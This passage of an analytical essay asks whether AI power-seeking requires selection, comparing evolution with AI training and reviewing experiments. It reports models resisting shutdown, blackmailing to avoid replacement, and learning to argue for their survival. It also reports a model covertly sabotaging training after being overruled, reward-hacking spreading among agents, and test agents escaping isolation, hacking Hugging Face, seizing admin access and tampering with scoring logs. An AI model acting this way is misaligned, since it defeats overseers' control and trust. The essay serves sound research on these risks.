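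Thorstad says that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state may want power without wanting to destroy all its rivals, since it may also give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

These examples show that wanting power doesn't determine how far an agent will go to get it. But in these examples other values hold the agent back, and if Byrnes is right, an agent trained purely by reinforcement would lack those values.

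Thorstad is more hopeful about language models, because they learn a lot about morality from text. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He contrasts this with a simpler agent that learned to open chests with keys. When there were plenty of keys, that agent collected them and ignored the chests, whereas a language model can explain why that would be a mistake.

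The refusal is evidence that a vague instruction need not produce a monstrous plan. It is weaker evidence about what an agent will do midway through a long task, when nobody has asked it a moral question. Understanding people's values also doesn't guarantee sharing them, so even Pinker's machine, which knows exactly what its makers meant, might not share theirs.

Thorstad's objections to the theorem itself are harder to answer. He proposes replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. An agent that enters Dreamland can move freely between its states but can never leave, and it does only something harmless there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has more states than the world outside, the theorem's method of counting implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Developers could then make an agent harmless by adding enough states to Dreamland.

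A defender of the theorem could reply that no sensible agent would care which sheep it was counting. That seems right, but then the number of states no longer matters by itself. Defenders have to say which differences between states an agent is likely to care about. Most of those probably do lie in the world outside. For example, an agent trained to cure diseases will care about patients and laboratories. This is a better reason than the theorem to expect an agent to avoid shutdown, but it relies on knowing something about the agent's goal.

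Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the values it has, and rearranging those values doesn't show what it might easily have wanted instead. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could not easily have had the opposite preference, even though swapping the two numbers would produce it. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 creates many more arrangements that favour a crime, without making the person any more likely to commit one. Krakovna and Kramar partly answer this objection by counting only goals that fit the agent's training. But training, like a good upbringing, doesn't cover every situation, and we don't expect well-raised people to choose at random in new ones.

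### What could take the place of a selective history

Biologists seldom face this problem, because they can infer a great deal about an animal's goals from its evolutionary history. A Pacific salmon leaves the ocean, swims up a river, spawns and dies. Someone who only counted possible goals would expect the fish to stay in the ocean, where it could live longer and go to more places. Biologists can explain the journey because they know that salmon that swam upriver left offspring. This gives them a fairly specific account of the fish's goals, so they don't need to average over every goal it might have.

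The theorems average over possible goals because they assume nothing about where goals come from. They therefore count against the claim that power-seeking needs a history of selection, but for the same reason they are poor at predicting what a particular trained model will do. Tarsney reaches nearly the same conclusion from the proof about rankings, under which some choices can't be predicted without knowing about the process that generates an agent's goals.

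Developers can record every reward they give a model during training, whereas biologists have to reconstruct the pressures on an animal's ancestors from fossils, genes and living relatives. But the record covers only the situations that came up in training. To predict behaviour in new situations, developers also need to know how the training method leads a network to generalise, which the counting in the power-seeking theorems leaves out. How a model generalises may depend partly on the characters it learned from text.

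Training could make power-seeking goals more or less common than they would be in a random draw. Developers have no use for an agent that prefers to be off, so they will tend to discard goals that favour shutdown. They also reward models for accepting correction, which removes some of the goals that favour resisting it. The theorems don't establish which effect is larger.

Developers can test whether the power-seeking theorems apply to trained systems by repeating the training, an option biologists don't have with evolution. They could train many copies of a small agent with different rewards and random starting points, put each in an unfamiliar situation with an off switch, and count how many resist being switched off. Zhong's 60 runs, which turned one small model into many different personas, show that repeating training on this scale is practical, although they didn't test for power-seeking.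 The largest models cost too much to train dozens of times, so developers would have to use smaller ones, which may be too weak to recognize why an off switch matters.

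## Whether training recreates the pressures that produce dominance

Biologists think chimpanzees are ready to fight for rank because they compete for mates and food. Training could favour similar behaviour if it contains similar contests, even though AI systems have no parents or offspring. Much depends on whether an agent in training can gain anything by obstructing another. Without such contests, we can infer little about trained systems' behaviour from dominance in animals.

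### Three processes compared

Gradient descent, reinforcement learning and natural selection all improve something through many small steps, so people easily treat them as the same thing. They differ in several ways:

| | Natural selection | Gradient descent in pretraining | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Heritable traits of individuals | Very little, since the algorithm calculates each change | The model's attempts at a task |
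| What carries over | Genes of the individuals that reproduce | The adjusted weights | Weights that make rewarded attempts more likely |
| What counts as success | Leaving more offspring than others | A lower prediction error | A higher reward |
| What has to survive | The individual, until it reproduces | Nothing | Nothing, though an agent may have to keep running to earn its reward |

Mutations arise whether or not they help the animal, whereas gradient descent calculates changes that should help. Reinforcement learning is closer to natural selection in this respect, because a reward can only strengthen behavior the model has already tried.

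An animal's success is relative. If its rivals raise twice as many young, its own descendants make up a smaller part of the next generation. A network that predicts a sentence well has a low error however well other networks predict it, so it can't lower its error by making another network worse.

Drexler argues that machine learning doesn't select for lasting individuals. This is true of the network, since each training step overwrites the old weights, but training can still reward an agent for keeping itself running during a task. Suppose an agent earns 1 for finishing a job, and a time limit cuts off one attempt in ten unless the agent first extends the limit. Attempts that extend it earn 1 and the others average 0.9, so training strengthens the habit of extending it.

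### Pope's case against the comparison

Quintin Pope, who developed shard theory with Turner, thinks evolution is a poor model of AI training. Pope (2023) wrote *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* in response to a prediction that AI systems will suddenly gain general abilities while the methods that keep them safe stop working. People who make this prediction often cite human history, because human abilities grew rapidly while human genes changed very little.

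According to Pope, evolution works on two levels. An animal's brain learns throughout its life, and selection slightly changes the genes that build brains from one generation to the next. What the animal learns is lost when it dies, so only the genetic changes accumulate. Even at two updates a second, a human brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while selection updates the genes once. Culture then allowed people to pass on some of what they had learned. Pope calculates that if only one part in 10,000 were passed on, culture would still advance about 100,000 times faster than genes.

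To copy evolution, AI developers would have to train a learner from scratch for billions of steps, make one small change to its design, delete it and start again. They don't, because it would waste nearly all their computing power. Researchers have tried milder forms of this two-level training. In one method that Pope describes, the inner level used 10 to 40 times as much computing power as the outer one, and later work removed most of the inner level and got about the same performance.

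Pope doesn't discuss dominance, but the argument applies to it. If evolution made a rival's submission rewarding, as Byrnes suggests, the equivalent in AI would be a process that tried a vast number of reward functions and kept the ones whose agents left the most copies. Developers instead choose the rewards themselves and try relatively few, so they are unlikely to arrive at such a reward in the same way.

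In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Pope's conditions for a repeat of human history are too strict. Pope wrote that developers would have to create an inner learner deliberately, give it billions of times more optimising power than the outer process, and leave it unsupervised. Mowshowitz replies that the inner learner need not be created deliberately and only has to be better than the outer process at the relevant things. He also thinks evolution must count as some evidence. If people had turned out to care mainly about spreading their genes, we would be more confident that a training process instils the goals it selects for, so the fact that they don't should make us less confident.

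In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Pope replied that the conditions applied only to a repeat by the same mechanism. He accepts that evolution and AI training share some causes, but argues that an outcome of evolution is informative about AI only if a shared cause plays a similar part in both. He thinks evolution's two-level structure largely prevents this, and considers learning within a human lifetime a better guide.

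This standard is sensible, and the comparison with dominance may partly meet it. The shared cause would be a contested reward, which an agent can get more of by making another agent yield. If learners respond to contested rewards as evolving populations do, some of the evidence from animals carries over. Economists proved a result on this point in the 1990s.

### Where learning and selection follow the same equation

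Biologists often describe selection with the replicator equation. For hawks and doves, it is:

rate of change of p = p × (average payoff to hawks − average payoff to everyone)

Here p is the share of hawks in the population. It rises while hawks earn more than the average and falls while they earn less.

Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, proved that a simple kind of learner follows the same equation. The learner has a certain probability of choosing each action. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives the rule by which it updates them after receiving a payoff u between 0 and 1:

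- The probability p of the action it just took becomes p + αu(1 − p).
- The probability q of any other action becomes q − αuq.

The number α (alpha) sets the step size. Any payoff above zero makes the action more likely next time, and a larger payoff increases its probability more. The learner's path over a fixed period approaches the path given by the replicator equation as the steps become very small and correspondingly more frequent.

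Suppose many identical learners meet in pairs to play a Hawk–Dove game with a resource worth 4 and an injury worth −10, and each plays hawk 10% of the time. Hawk play earns 4 − 7 × 0.1 = 3.3 on average, and dove play earns 2 − 2 × 0.1 = 1.8. The average over all play is 0.1 × 3.3 + 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.95. Under the replicator equation, the share of hawk play grows at a rate of 0.1 × (3.3 − 1.95) = 0.135.

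The learning rule gives the same answer. It needs payoffs between 0 and 1, so we can add 3 to every payoff and divide by 7. Hawk play then earns 0.9 on average and dove play about 0.686. With α at 0.1, one step works out as follows:

| Action | How often the learner takes it | Average probability of hawk afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 10% | 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.181 |
| Dove | 90% | 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.686 × 0.1 = 0.093 |

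Averaged over both rows, hawk play rises from 10% to about 10.2%. The learner usually plays dove, which makes it slightly less inclined to play hawk, but the rewards from its occasional hawk plays are large enough to outweigh this. Hawk play keeps rising until it reaches 40%, where both actions earn the same. Learning thus reaches the same mix as natural selection, without births or deaths. Börgers and Sarin call their result a "non-biological interpretation of evolutionary game theory".

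Hawk play grows because the players are competing for a resource. To remove the competition, suppose each player receives the sum of both players' payoffs. Two hawks then get −6 each, and any other pair gets 4 each. At 10% hawk play, a hawk earns 0.1 × (−6) + 0.9 × 4 = 3 on average and a dove earns 4, so the same learning rule makes hawk play less common.

The 40% result assumes that the learners stay alike, but two learners that meet only each other can become different. Suppose Ann plays hawk 41% of the time and Bob 39%. Against Bob, Ann earns 1.27 from hawk and 1.22 from dove, so she tends to play hawk more. Against Ann, Bob earns 1.13 from hawk and 1.18 from dove, so he tends to play hawk less. The gap widens until Ann always attacks and Bob always yields. A difference of two percentage points between learners who follow the same learning rule has then produced a dominance relation in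 the biologist's sense.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* concludes that self-interested agents training in a contested environment will settle at a level of aggression set by the value of the prize and the losses from conflict. This conclusion is too simple for pairs like Ann and Bob, but both cases imply that developers can reduce aggression by changing what the agents compete for, without changing the learning algorithm.

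### What the equation leaves out

Modern AI systems calculate action probabilities from millions or billions of shared weights rather than storing each probability separately, so training on one situation also changes what they do in others. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) notes that ordinary gradient ascent, which adjusts a system to increase its reward, closely resembles the replicator equation but doesn't quite match it, whereas a variant called natural gradient ascent does. Because of this difference, ordinary gradient ascent is slower to strengthen actions the system rarely tries. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) describes an update for neural networks that matches a version of the replicator equation exactly, but only when each action has its own entry in a table.

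The equation also leaves out power that builds up. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) points out that results of this kind mainly cover one-off games, in which actions determine payoffs but don't change the environment. The Hawk–Dove learner faces the same choice however often it wins. But an agent that gains a password or a bigger budget can do more on its next task, which is much of what makes power worth seeking.

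The equation also cannot produce new behaviour. If the probability of playing hawk is exactly zero, it stays at zero. Learning methods that keep experimenting behave as if the equation had an extra term that works like mutation. But these learners still choose from a fixed list of actions, whereas a language-model agent can come up with plans that nobody listed.

The equation doesn't include a motive either. A 40% chance of attacking could come from a habit, a calculation or a love of winning. So the proof shows that pressure towards aggression can exist without reproduction, but not that it creates a desire for power.

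Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015) see a much broader likeness between learning and evolution. In *Evolutionary Connectionism*, they use models of learning in neural networks to explain how evolution changes the way organisms develop and interact, which in turn changes how they evolve. They argue that some processes in learning and evolution are functionally equivalent. If they are right, Pope's objection to the comparison is too sweeping, but we can't infer from a general likeness which behaviours a given training process will favour.

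### Agents that trained against each other

Neural network agents have learned to be aggressive in experiments. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents on a game called Gathering. The agents move around a grid and earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect, and the apples grow back after a delay. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent for a set time. Hitting a rival earns no reward, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself.

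The researchers varied how fast the apples grew back and how long a player stayed out of the game after two hits. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often if apples were scarce or removals were long. They fired less if apples were plentiful and removals were short. The differences appeared early in training, and when further training changed the firing rate, it almost always raised it.

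This is a clear case of learned aggression that serves another goal, and it fits the biologists' view that fighting depends on whether a rival's absence leaves more for the winner. The same learning method could also produce cooperation. In a second game, two wolves hunted prey, and both earned a reward if they were close together at the capture. They hunted together more when the researchers raised that reward.

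Gathering had only two players, which is too few for a pecking order. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) trained 300 populations of six agents on a version of Hawk–Dove called Chicken. When a hawk met a dove, the hawk earned 5 and the dove lost 2. Two hawks lost 10 each, and two doves neither gained nor lost anything. Each agent had its own network, met opponents at random, and could see only which opponent it was facing.

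Pairs settled into relations in which one agent attacked and the other yielded, as Ann and Bob did. The 300 populations produced 248 different hierarchies, and only 17 of these contained a cycle like the ones Schjelderup-Ebbe reported in hens. If each of the 15 pairs among six agents had settled at random, about 2% of hierarchies would have been free of cycles, but 93% were. The calculation for two learners doesn't explain why cycles were so rare. One possible reason is that a network that learns to attack one opponent becomes more inclined to attack the others, much like the winner effect in animals.

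Recognition also mattered. The more often the researchers replaced an opponent's identity with a random number, the weaker the dominance relations became. This fits the biologists' condition that the same individuals must meet repeatedly and, in species such as paper wasps, recognize one another.

The hierarchies could also persist after most of their members were replaced. Rachum and colleagues grouped two experienced agents from a population with four untrained ones. The ranking the newcomers formed among themselves matched that of the four agents they replaced with a median accuracy of 80%, where chance would give 50%. A high-ranking agent keeps playing hawk against those below it, so any newcomer that challenges it loses 10.

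Rachum and colleagues also find similarities to real hens and mice. The comparison with mice is weak evidence, because they chose the learning rate that made the results most alike. A more useful comparison is with SocDom, an earlier simulation by Olof Leimar that combined learning with simulated evolution. They report that its results were similar to theirs, even though their own agents only learned, so simulated evolution doesn't seem necessary for a hierarchy to form.

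These experiments are good evidence that dominance does not require natural selection, but much weaker evidence that AI systems in general will seek dominance. In both games, the designers made part of one agent's reward depend on another agent's loss. The same limitation applies to OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment.

### Language models in a struggle for energy

Language models can face a contest they weren't trained for. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed eight models in a simulated world with limited energy. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, and it dies when it runs out. It can collect energy, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The researchers explained these rules to the agents but didn't tell them to survive. The models' weights stayed fixed, so no agent could learn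 aggression from rewards in the simulation.

In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no other energy available. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and two Gemini models attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83% of trials. Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the instructions reduced GPT-4o's attacks to 17% of trials. It also stopped Gemini 2.5 Flash from attacking but made no difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

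These results are too weak to support Masumori and Ikegami's view that the models have genuine survival instincts absorbed from human writing. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests very few trials for each model, perhaps only six. If there were six, a drop from 83% to 17% would be a drop from five attacks to one. The instructions also told the agents that they could kill others for their energy, which is a strong hint. If one sentence about a game can remove most of a model's aggression, a role learned from text explains the behaviour at least as well as an instinct does.

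A second test put survival in conflict with a task. The researchers told agents to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps, and in some trials the path led through poison that would kill them "soon". In those trials, four models followed the instruction only a third of the time, while three others walked into the poison every time. Three of the four had always complied when the path was safe, but the fourth, GPT-4o-mini, had complied only half the time. The models that held back may have done so to survive, or because they expected the poison to kill them before they could complete the task.

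The study is small and its models are now old, but it shows that models can become aggressive under scarcity in deployment without any training in the contest itself. However, the models differed far more from one another than they would if scarcity affected all models in the same way, so what each had learned earlier must matter a great deal.

### Cheating that spreads by imitation

Selection also needs a way for successful behaviour to spread. When agents can see one another's work, they can copy it without any change to their weights. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, mostly copies of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions were not to write code specially for the tests, and to stop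 and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In another experiment, agents worked in teams and could open a record of the code their teammates had submitted, with code that passed the tests marked as accepted. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. The agents who cheated wrote their own code, so they were imitating a method rather than copying a file.

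Agents were more likely to cheat after seeing a cheat that had been accepted, but some also cheated after seeing one that had been rejected. Adding a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one of these cheats also cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and nothing was labelled "accepted". On one problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Warnings from honest agents kept the share at 12%. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

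The spread of methods among agents has some features of natural selection, since methods vary and agents copy accepted ones more often. But inheritance from one agent to the next is weak. Within one conversation, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the corresponding figures were 39% and 32%.

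The models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat. Other Claude models may behave differently. Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did. In another study Vaid cites, by Paglieri and colleagues, agents reported a cheat to their group but had no tools to stop it from spreading.

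No agent in Vaid's experiments gained anything from another's failure, so none of this is dominance. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. But in one experiment without a planted cheat, 133 of 408 agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions which stated that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Vaid did not test whether agents pick up the use of master credentials from one another the way they picked up cheating. If they do, a few cases of power-seeking could become many without any contest or further training.

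### How much of training is competitive

There seems to be no public account of how much of the leading models' training involves competition between agents. Published outlines suggest that little of it does. Pretraining rewards accurate prediction, and later training relies largely on human ratings and automatic checks. A model that writes correct code passes an automatic check regardless of how other models perform.

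Some of this training gives a model no practice in making others yield, even though it looks competitive. Human raters often choose the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning makes some answers more likely at the expense of others. But both answers may come from the same model, and neither can interfere with the other. An agent in Gathering could earn more by removing its rival, whereas a model solving a mathematics problem has no rival to remove.

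In self-play, a system trains by competing against copies or earlier versions of itself, as the board-game program AlphaZero did. In population-based training, developers train many versions at once and replace the weaker ones with altered copies of the stronger, which meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. If the versions also play against each other, one can succeed only if another loses, and this combination is the closest that AI training comes to the pressures behind dominance.

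Even so, AlphaZero trained entirely through competition and, like other game programs, did not seek power outside the game. Competition in training is therefore not enough to produce power-seeking in the wider world. The agent must also be able to win by gaining resources or blocking rivals, and what it learns must carry over to other settings.

Pope argues that self-play is hard to extend beyond games because something has to judge reliably which attempt was better. The rules do this in chess, and a proof checker does it in mathematics. Nobody has a quick and reliable way to tell which of two scientific theories or military strategies is better. This probably limits competitive training, but less where the outcome of a contest is clear. For example, it is easy to measure how much money a trading agent made or whether an attacker got into a network. In both cases, an agent may benefit from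 taking resources or access away from others.

Developers may have more reason to train agents together as they deploy more of them in teams. The effect of joint training will depend on how they assign rewards. If each agent earns credit only for the jobs it finishes itself, and computing time is short, an agent can gain by taking time from its teammates. If the whole team earns one reward, that incentive disappears, as it did for hawks that received the sum of both payoffs. But the team can still compete with outsiders, including people who want the same computers for something else.

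Contests in deployment could also influence later training. Pope worries more about AI systems that keep refining their own training data than about systems that help with AI research, because the data has more influence on a model's values and could create "strange feedback loops". If developers train new models on work that earlier agents got accepted, the training data may include methods that succeeded by breaking rules or crowding out other agents. Vaid considers it an open problem whether training on an accepted cheat would cause lasting misbehaviour.

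## What tests of current models show

As far as outsiders can tell, today's leading models have done little of their training by competing with one another. If they seek power anyway, the pressures behind dominance in animals can't be the only cause. Researchers have mostly tested for power-seeking by placing trained models in invented situations, and in 2026 several companies also had real incidents to study.

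### What each position predicts

If power-seeking requires a history of selection, current models should have no motive to stay in operation or gain control. Any apparent motive of this kind should be role-play that changes when researchers change the scenario. If the usefulness of power is enough to produce power-seeking, a model should resist shutdown while it has a task to finish and accept shutdown afterwards, and better planners should resist more. If motives come from training text and reward, models of similar ability should behave differently in identical situations after different training.

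Under both accounts, a new scenario could change the behaviour of a model that plays the rebellious machine from science fiction, because the model learned that role from text. The accounts differ on whether the behaviour also appears when nothing suggests fiction, and on whether training can make a role persist across situations. Hendrycks's claim about competition between developers is harder to test this way because it concerns change over many generations of models.

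### Resistance to shutdown

The research group Palisade gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Partway through, each model saw a notice that asking for the next problem would shut it down. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and answered more problems in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user told the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction put shutdown above everything else.

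Thorstad finds the high rates of shutdown resistance unsurprising, because the models had a task to finish and no reason to think shutdown would do anything but interrupt it. He adds that the experiment covered a single harmless task and that most of the resistance came from one of the thirteen models. These are good reasons not to conclude that a model would resist shutdown while causing a catastrophe, but they don't explain why models resisted at all.

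*Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, offers an explanation. The team ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version, and counted a run as compliant only if Gemini went along with the shutdown at once:

| What Gemini was facing | Compliant runs |
|---|---|
| Instructions to solve the problems, then a surprise shutdown notice | 7% |
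| The same, with advance warning that it must comply with any such notice | 84% |
| The same, with a statement that complying comes before everything else, and how to do it | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that the shutdown will wipe Gemini and replace it | 100% |
| The original instructions, with the notice arriving only after Gemini has handed in its answers | 100% |

Many of the failures in the first version were mild, such as trying to hand in the answers early. Whenever Gemini failed to comply in the second version, it mentioned completing the task or saving its work in its written reasoning. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in every run of the last three versions, with 500 runs of each.

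This is close to what the usefulness account predicts, since Gemini resisted while it had unfinished work and stopped resisting once the work was done. The results also count against the idea that Gemini has survival as a strong terminal goal, because the threat of deletion did not lower compliance. The DeepMind team concluded that Gemini couldn't tell which of the user's two instructions took priority. Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than DeepMind's, even in DeepMind's own test, so small differences in wording evidently matter a lot.

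Readers argued at length over whether unclear instructions and instrumental convergence are rival explanations. One reader thought they were compatible, because the model infers that being switched off would stop it from finishing, which is the reasoning Omohundro described, and a clear instruction merely outweighs that reasoning. One of the researchers replied that this was only "narrow" instrumental convergence, tied to a job the user had just assigned, and that a model that protected itself whatever its instructions were would be really frightening. The reader answered that a model needs no lasting goal to be dangerous if it reaches the same conclusion again in every session.

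The reader seems right about the cause, since ambiguity left Gemini with a choice and the unfinished task explains what it chose. The researcher has a point about the danger, because a tendency that one sentence removes is much easier to manage than one that survives it. But somebody has to think of that sentence, just as the designers of Russell's coffee robot could forbid any particular plan only if they foresaw it.

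### Blackmail with and without a goal

In a 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", its term for an agent acting on its own aims against its instructions, Anthropic gave models access to the emails of a fictional company. The emails revealed that a supervisor was going to shut the model down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Many models threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. According to Fortune (2025), Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

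Anthropic found that most models still resorted to blackmail when they had no assigned goal and the emails said that their replacement would have the same priorities, as a reader of *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* pointed out. Instrumental reasoning explains this poorly. On Bostrom's account, an agent protects itself mainly so that something will go on pursuing its goal, and here the replacement would have done that.

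Some models reasoned that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be bad for it. One wrote that nobody could verify the claim about the replacement's priorities, which would at least make blackmail a sensible means to its goals. Others went straight to statements like "Self-preservation is critical." Anthropic suspected a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests, and doubts about whether the situation was real.

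### What happens when developers change the training

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) now attribute the blackmail largely to gaps in Anthropic's training in good behaviour, which left Claude to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining. They also considered whether that training had accidentally encouraged the blackmail, or whether it was a side effect of other training. Nearly all of the training in good behaviour had consisted of conversations, so Claude had little practice in behaving well while using tools. When given the emails, it continued them like a dramatic story, and in many stories about AI, the AI turns against people.

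In a related test, in which a model could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, even though sabotage was equally useful under every name.

The researchers also took a freshly pretrained model and trained it further on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude and on fictional stories in which AI systems behave admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories had not been written around blackmail or similar tests. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

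Across three tests, training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations very similar to those in the tests reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI gives careful advice to a user with an ethical dilemma, worked as well as training on the largest set of examples with reasons.

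These experiments are the best support so far for the view that models learn such motives, although a treatment that works doesn't prove what caused the problem. The effect of the name is more direct evidence because it appeared without further training.

Researchers can also train models to behave this way. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training models on answers to single questions that treat the models' continued operation as worth preserving. For example, when asked whether it is alive, the model says that it isn't in the biological sense, then explains that a shutdown would lose unfinished work and what it has learned about its user. The researchers then tested the models in 36 conversations of up to eight turns about shutdown, replacement and similar threats. The habit of arguing for survival carried over to these conversations.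 One conversation that scored 8 out of 10 for self-preservation contained open pleading but no refusal or deception. The study therefore shows that a model can learn to argue for its survival from a few examples, but it provides less evidence about whether the model would act to protect itself.

### Reinforcement learning compared with human feedback

If reward teaches models to seek power, models that earn reward for completing tasks should seek it more than models trained mainly to please human raters. He et al. designed a benchmark, InstrumentalEval, to make this comparison in 2025. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) describes it as 76 scenarios in six categories, including evading shutdown, self-replication and deception. The tested model writes one response to each scenario, and a second model judges whether the response proposes or endorses such a strategy.

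Such a comparison can't isolate the effect of reward well. Models trained heavily on tasks also tend to be better planners, so a higher score would fit the usefulness account too. Training on human ratings is usually reinforcement learning as well. Also, endorsing a plan in writing is easier than carrying it out.

Following one model through its training gives a cleaner comparison, and the two best-documented cases had opposite results. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude's behaviour in their tests improved during reinforcement learning, even in the model trained without extra stories. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a training run in which a model increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of its tools, and reinforcement then strengthened this behaviour. So whether reinforcement learning pushes models towards power-seeking depends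 on which behaviour earns the reward, including behaviour that the scoring fails to catch.

### Newer models

The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards no longer resort to blackmail in the original blackmail test. Part of this improvement may be limited to situations like the test. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios that resembled it, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios.

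In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in newer models. In one scenario, an agent works on a fictional research project that is about to train a model in a way that may remove that model's ability to withdraw consent. The agent has objected twice, and the project leader has overruled it and restricted where it can post. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times on each of 12 models.

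Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the training in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one, it arranged for the training to have no effect, reported success, and admitted the change only when the leader asked pointed questions. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once, and the other ten models never did. Open interference was common, however. Each model except Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped or altered the work without permission, and told the team, in 2 to 13 of its 20 runs.

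Unclear instructions can't explain this, because the leader had said the decision was final. The interference didn't help with the assigned task either, which was to carry out the training. The agents seem to have acted on a moral objection, which must have come from their own training or from the history supplied in the scenario. By interfering, they kept some control over the outcome, which is power-seeking in a modest sense, but no agent tried to gain anything for later use.

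The differences between models are striking but hard to interpret. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) argues that differences between companies' models in Palisade's test point to particular training choices rather than something inherent in language models. That is plausible, and ability alone doesn't easily explain why Grok 4 still resisted after clear instructions, since GPT-5 was just as resistant until the instructions changed. But a model's rank doesn't carry over from one test to another. Grok 4.3 was among the models that interfered least in the research scenario. Lynch and colleagues also developed that scenario largely by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so other models might have done worse in a scenario fitted to them.

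### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they found ways to communicate, got onto the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. An unreleased OpenAI model, running without many of the safeguards that protect the company's products, did most of this.

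METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents took part over the week. Within four hours they had a way to cheat on every task in the test. They spent the following days trying to make the scoring system accept the cheat, and some tried to tamper with its logs.

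According to OpenAI, most of the agents already had the answers they needed, but had read online that the scoring would also check how they got them. The version OpenAI was using did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores. The tasks also encouraged persistence. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

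Most of this looks like large-scale instrumental power-seeking, in which agents wanted high scores and took access and credentials because they expected these to help. The mistake about the scoring doesn't change that, and it fits Taylor's warning that a model may seek power based on a bad plan.

Some agents went further and stopped reasoning about their own tasks. They began gathering access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. One noted that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. This is the clearest case yet of AI agents pursuing power as a general resource, but it doesn't show that they valued power for its own sake, since the group was still trying to pass the test. Other agents, including one that wrote "Clearly unethical. We won't," read the same messages and refused to join in.

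### Zeal and the pursuit of power

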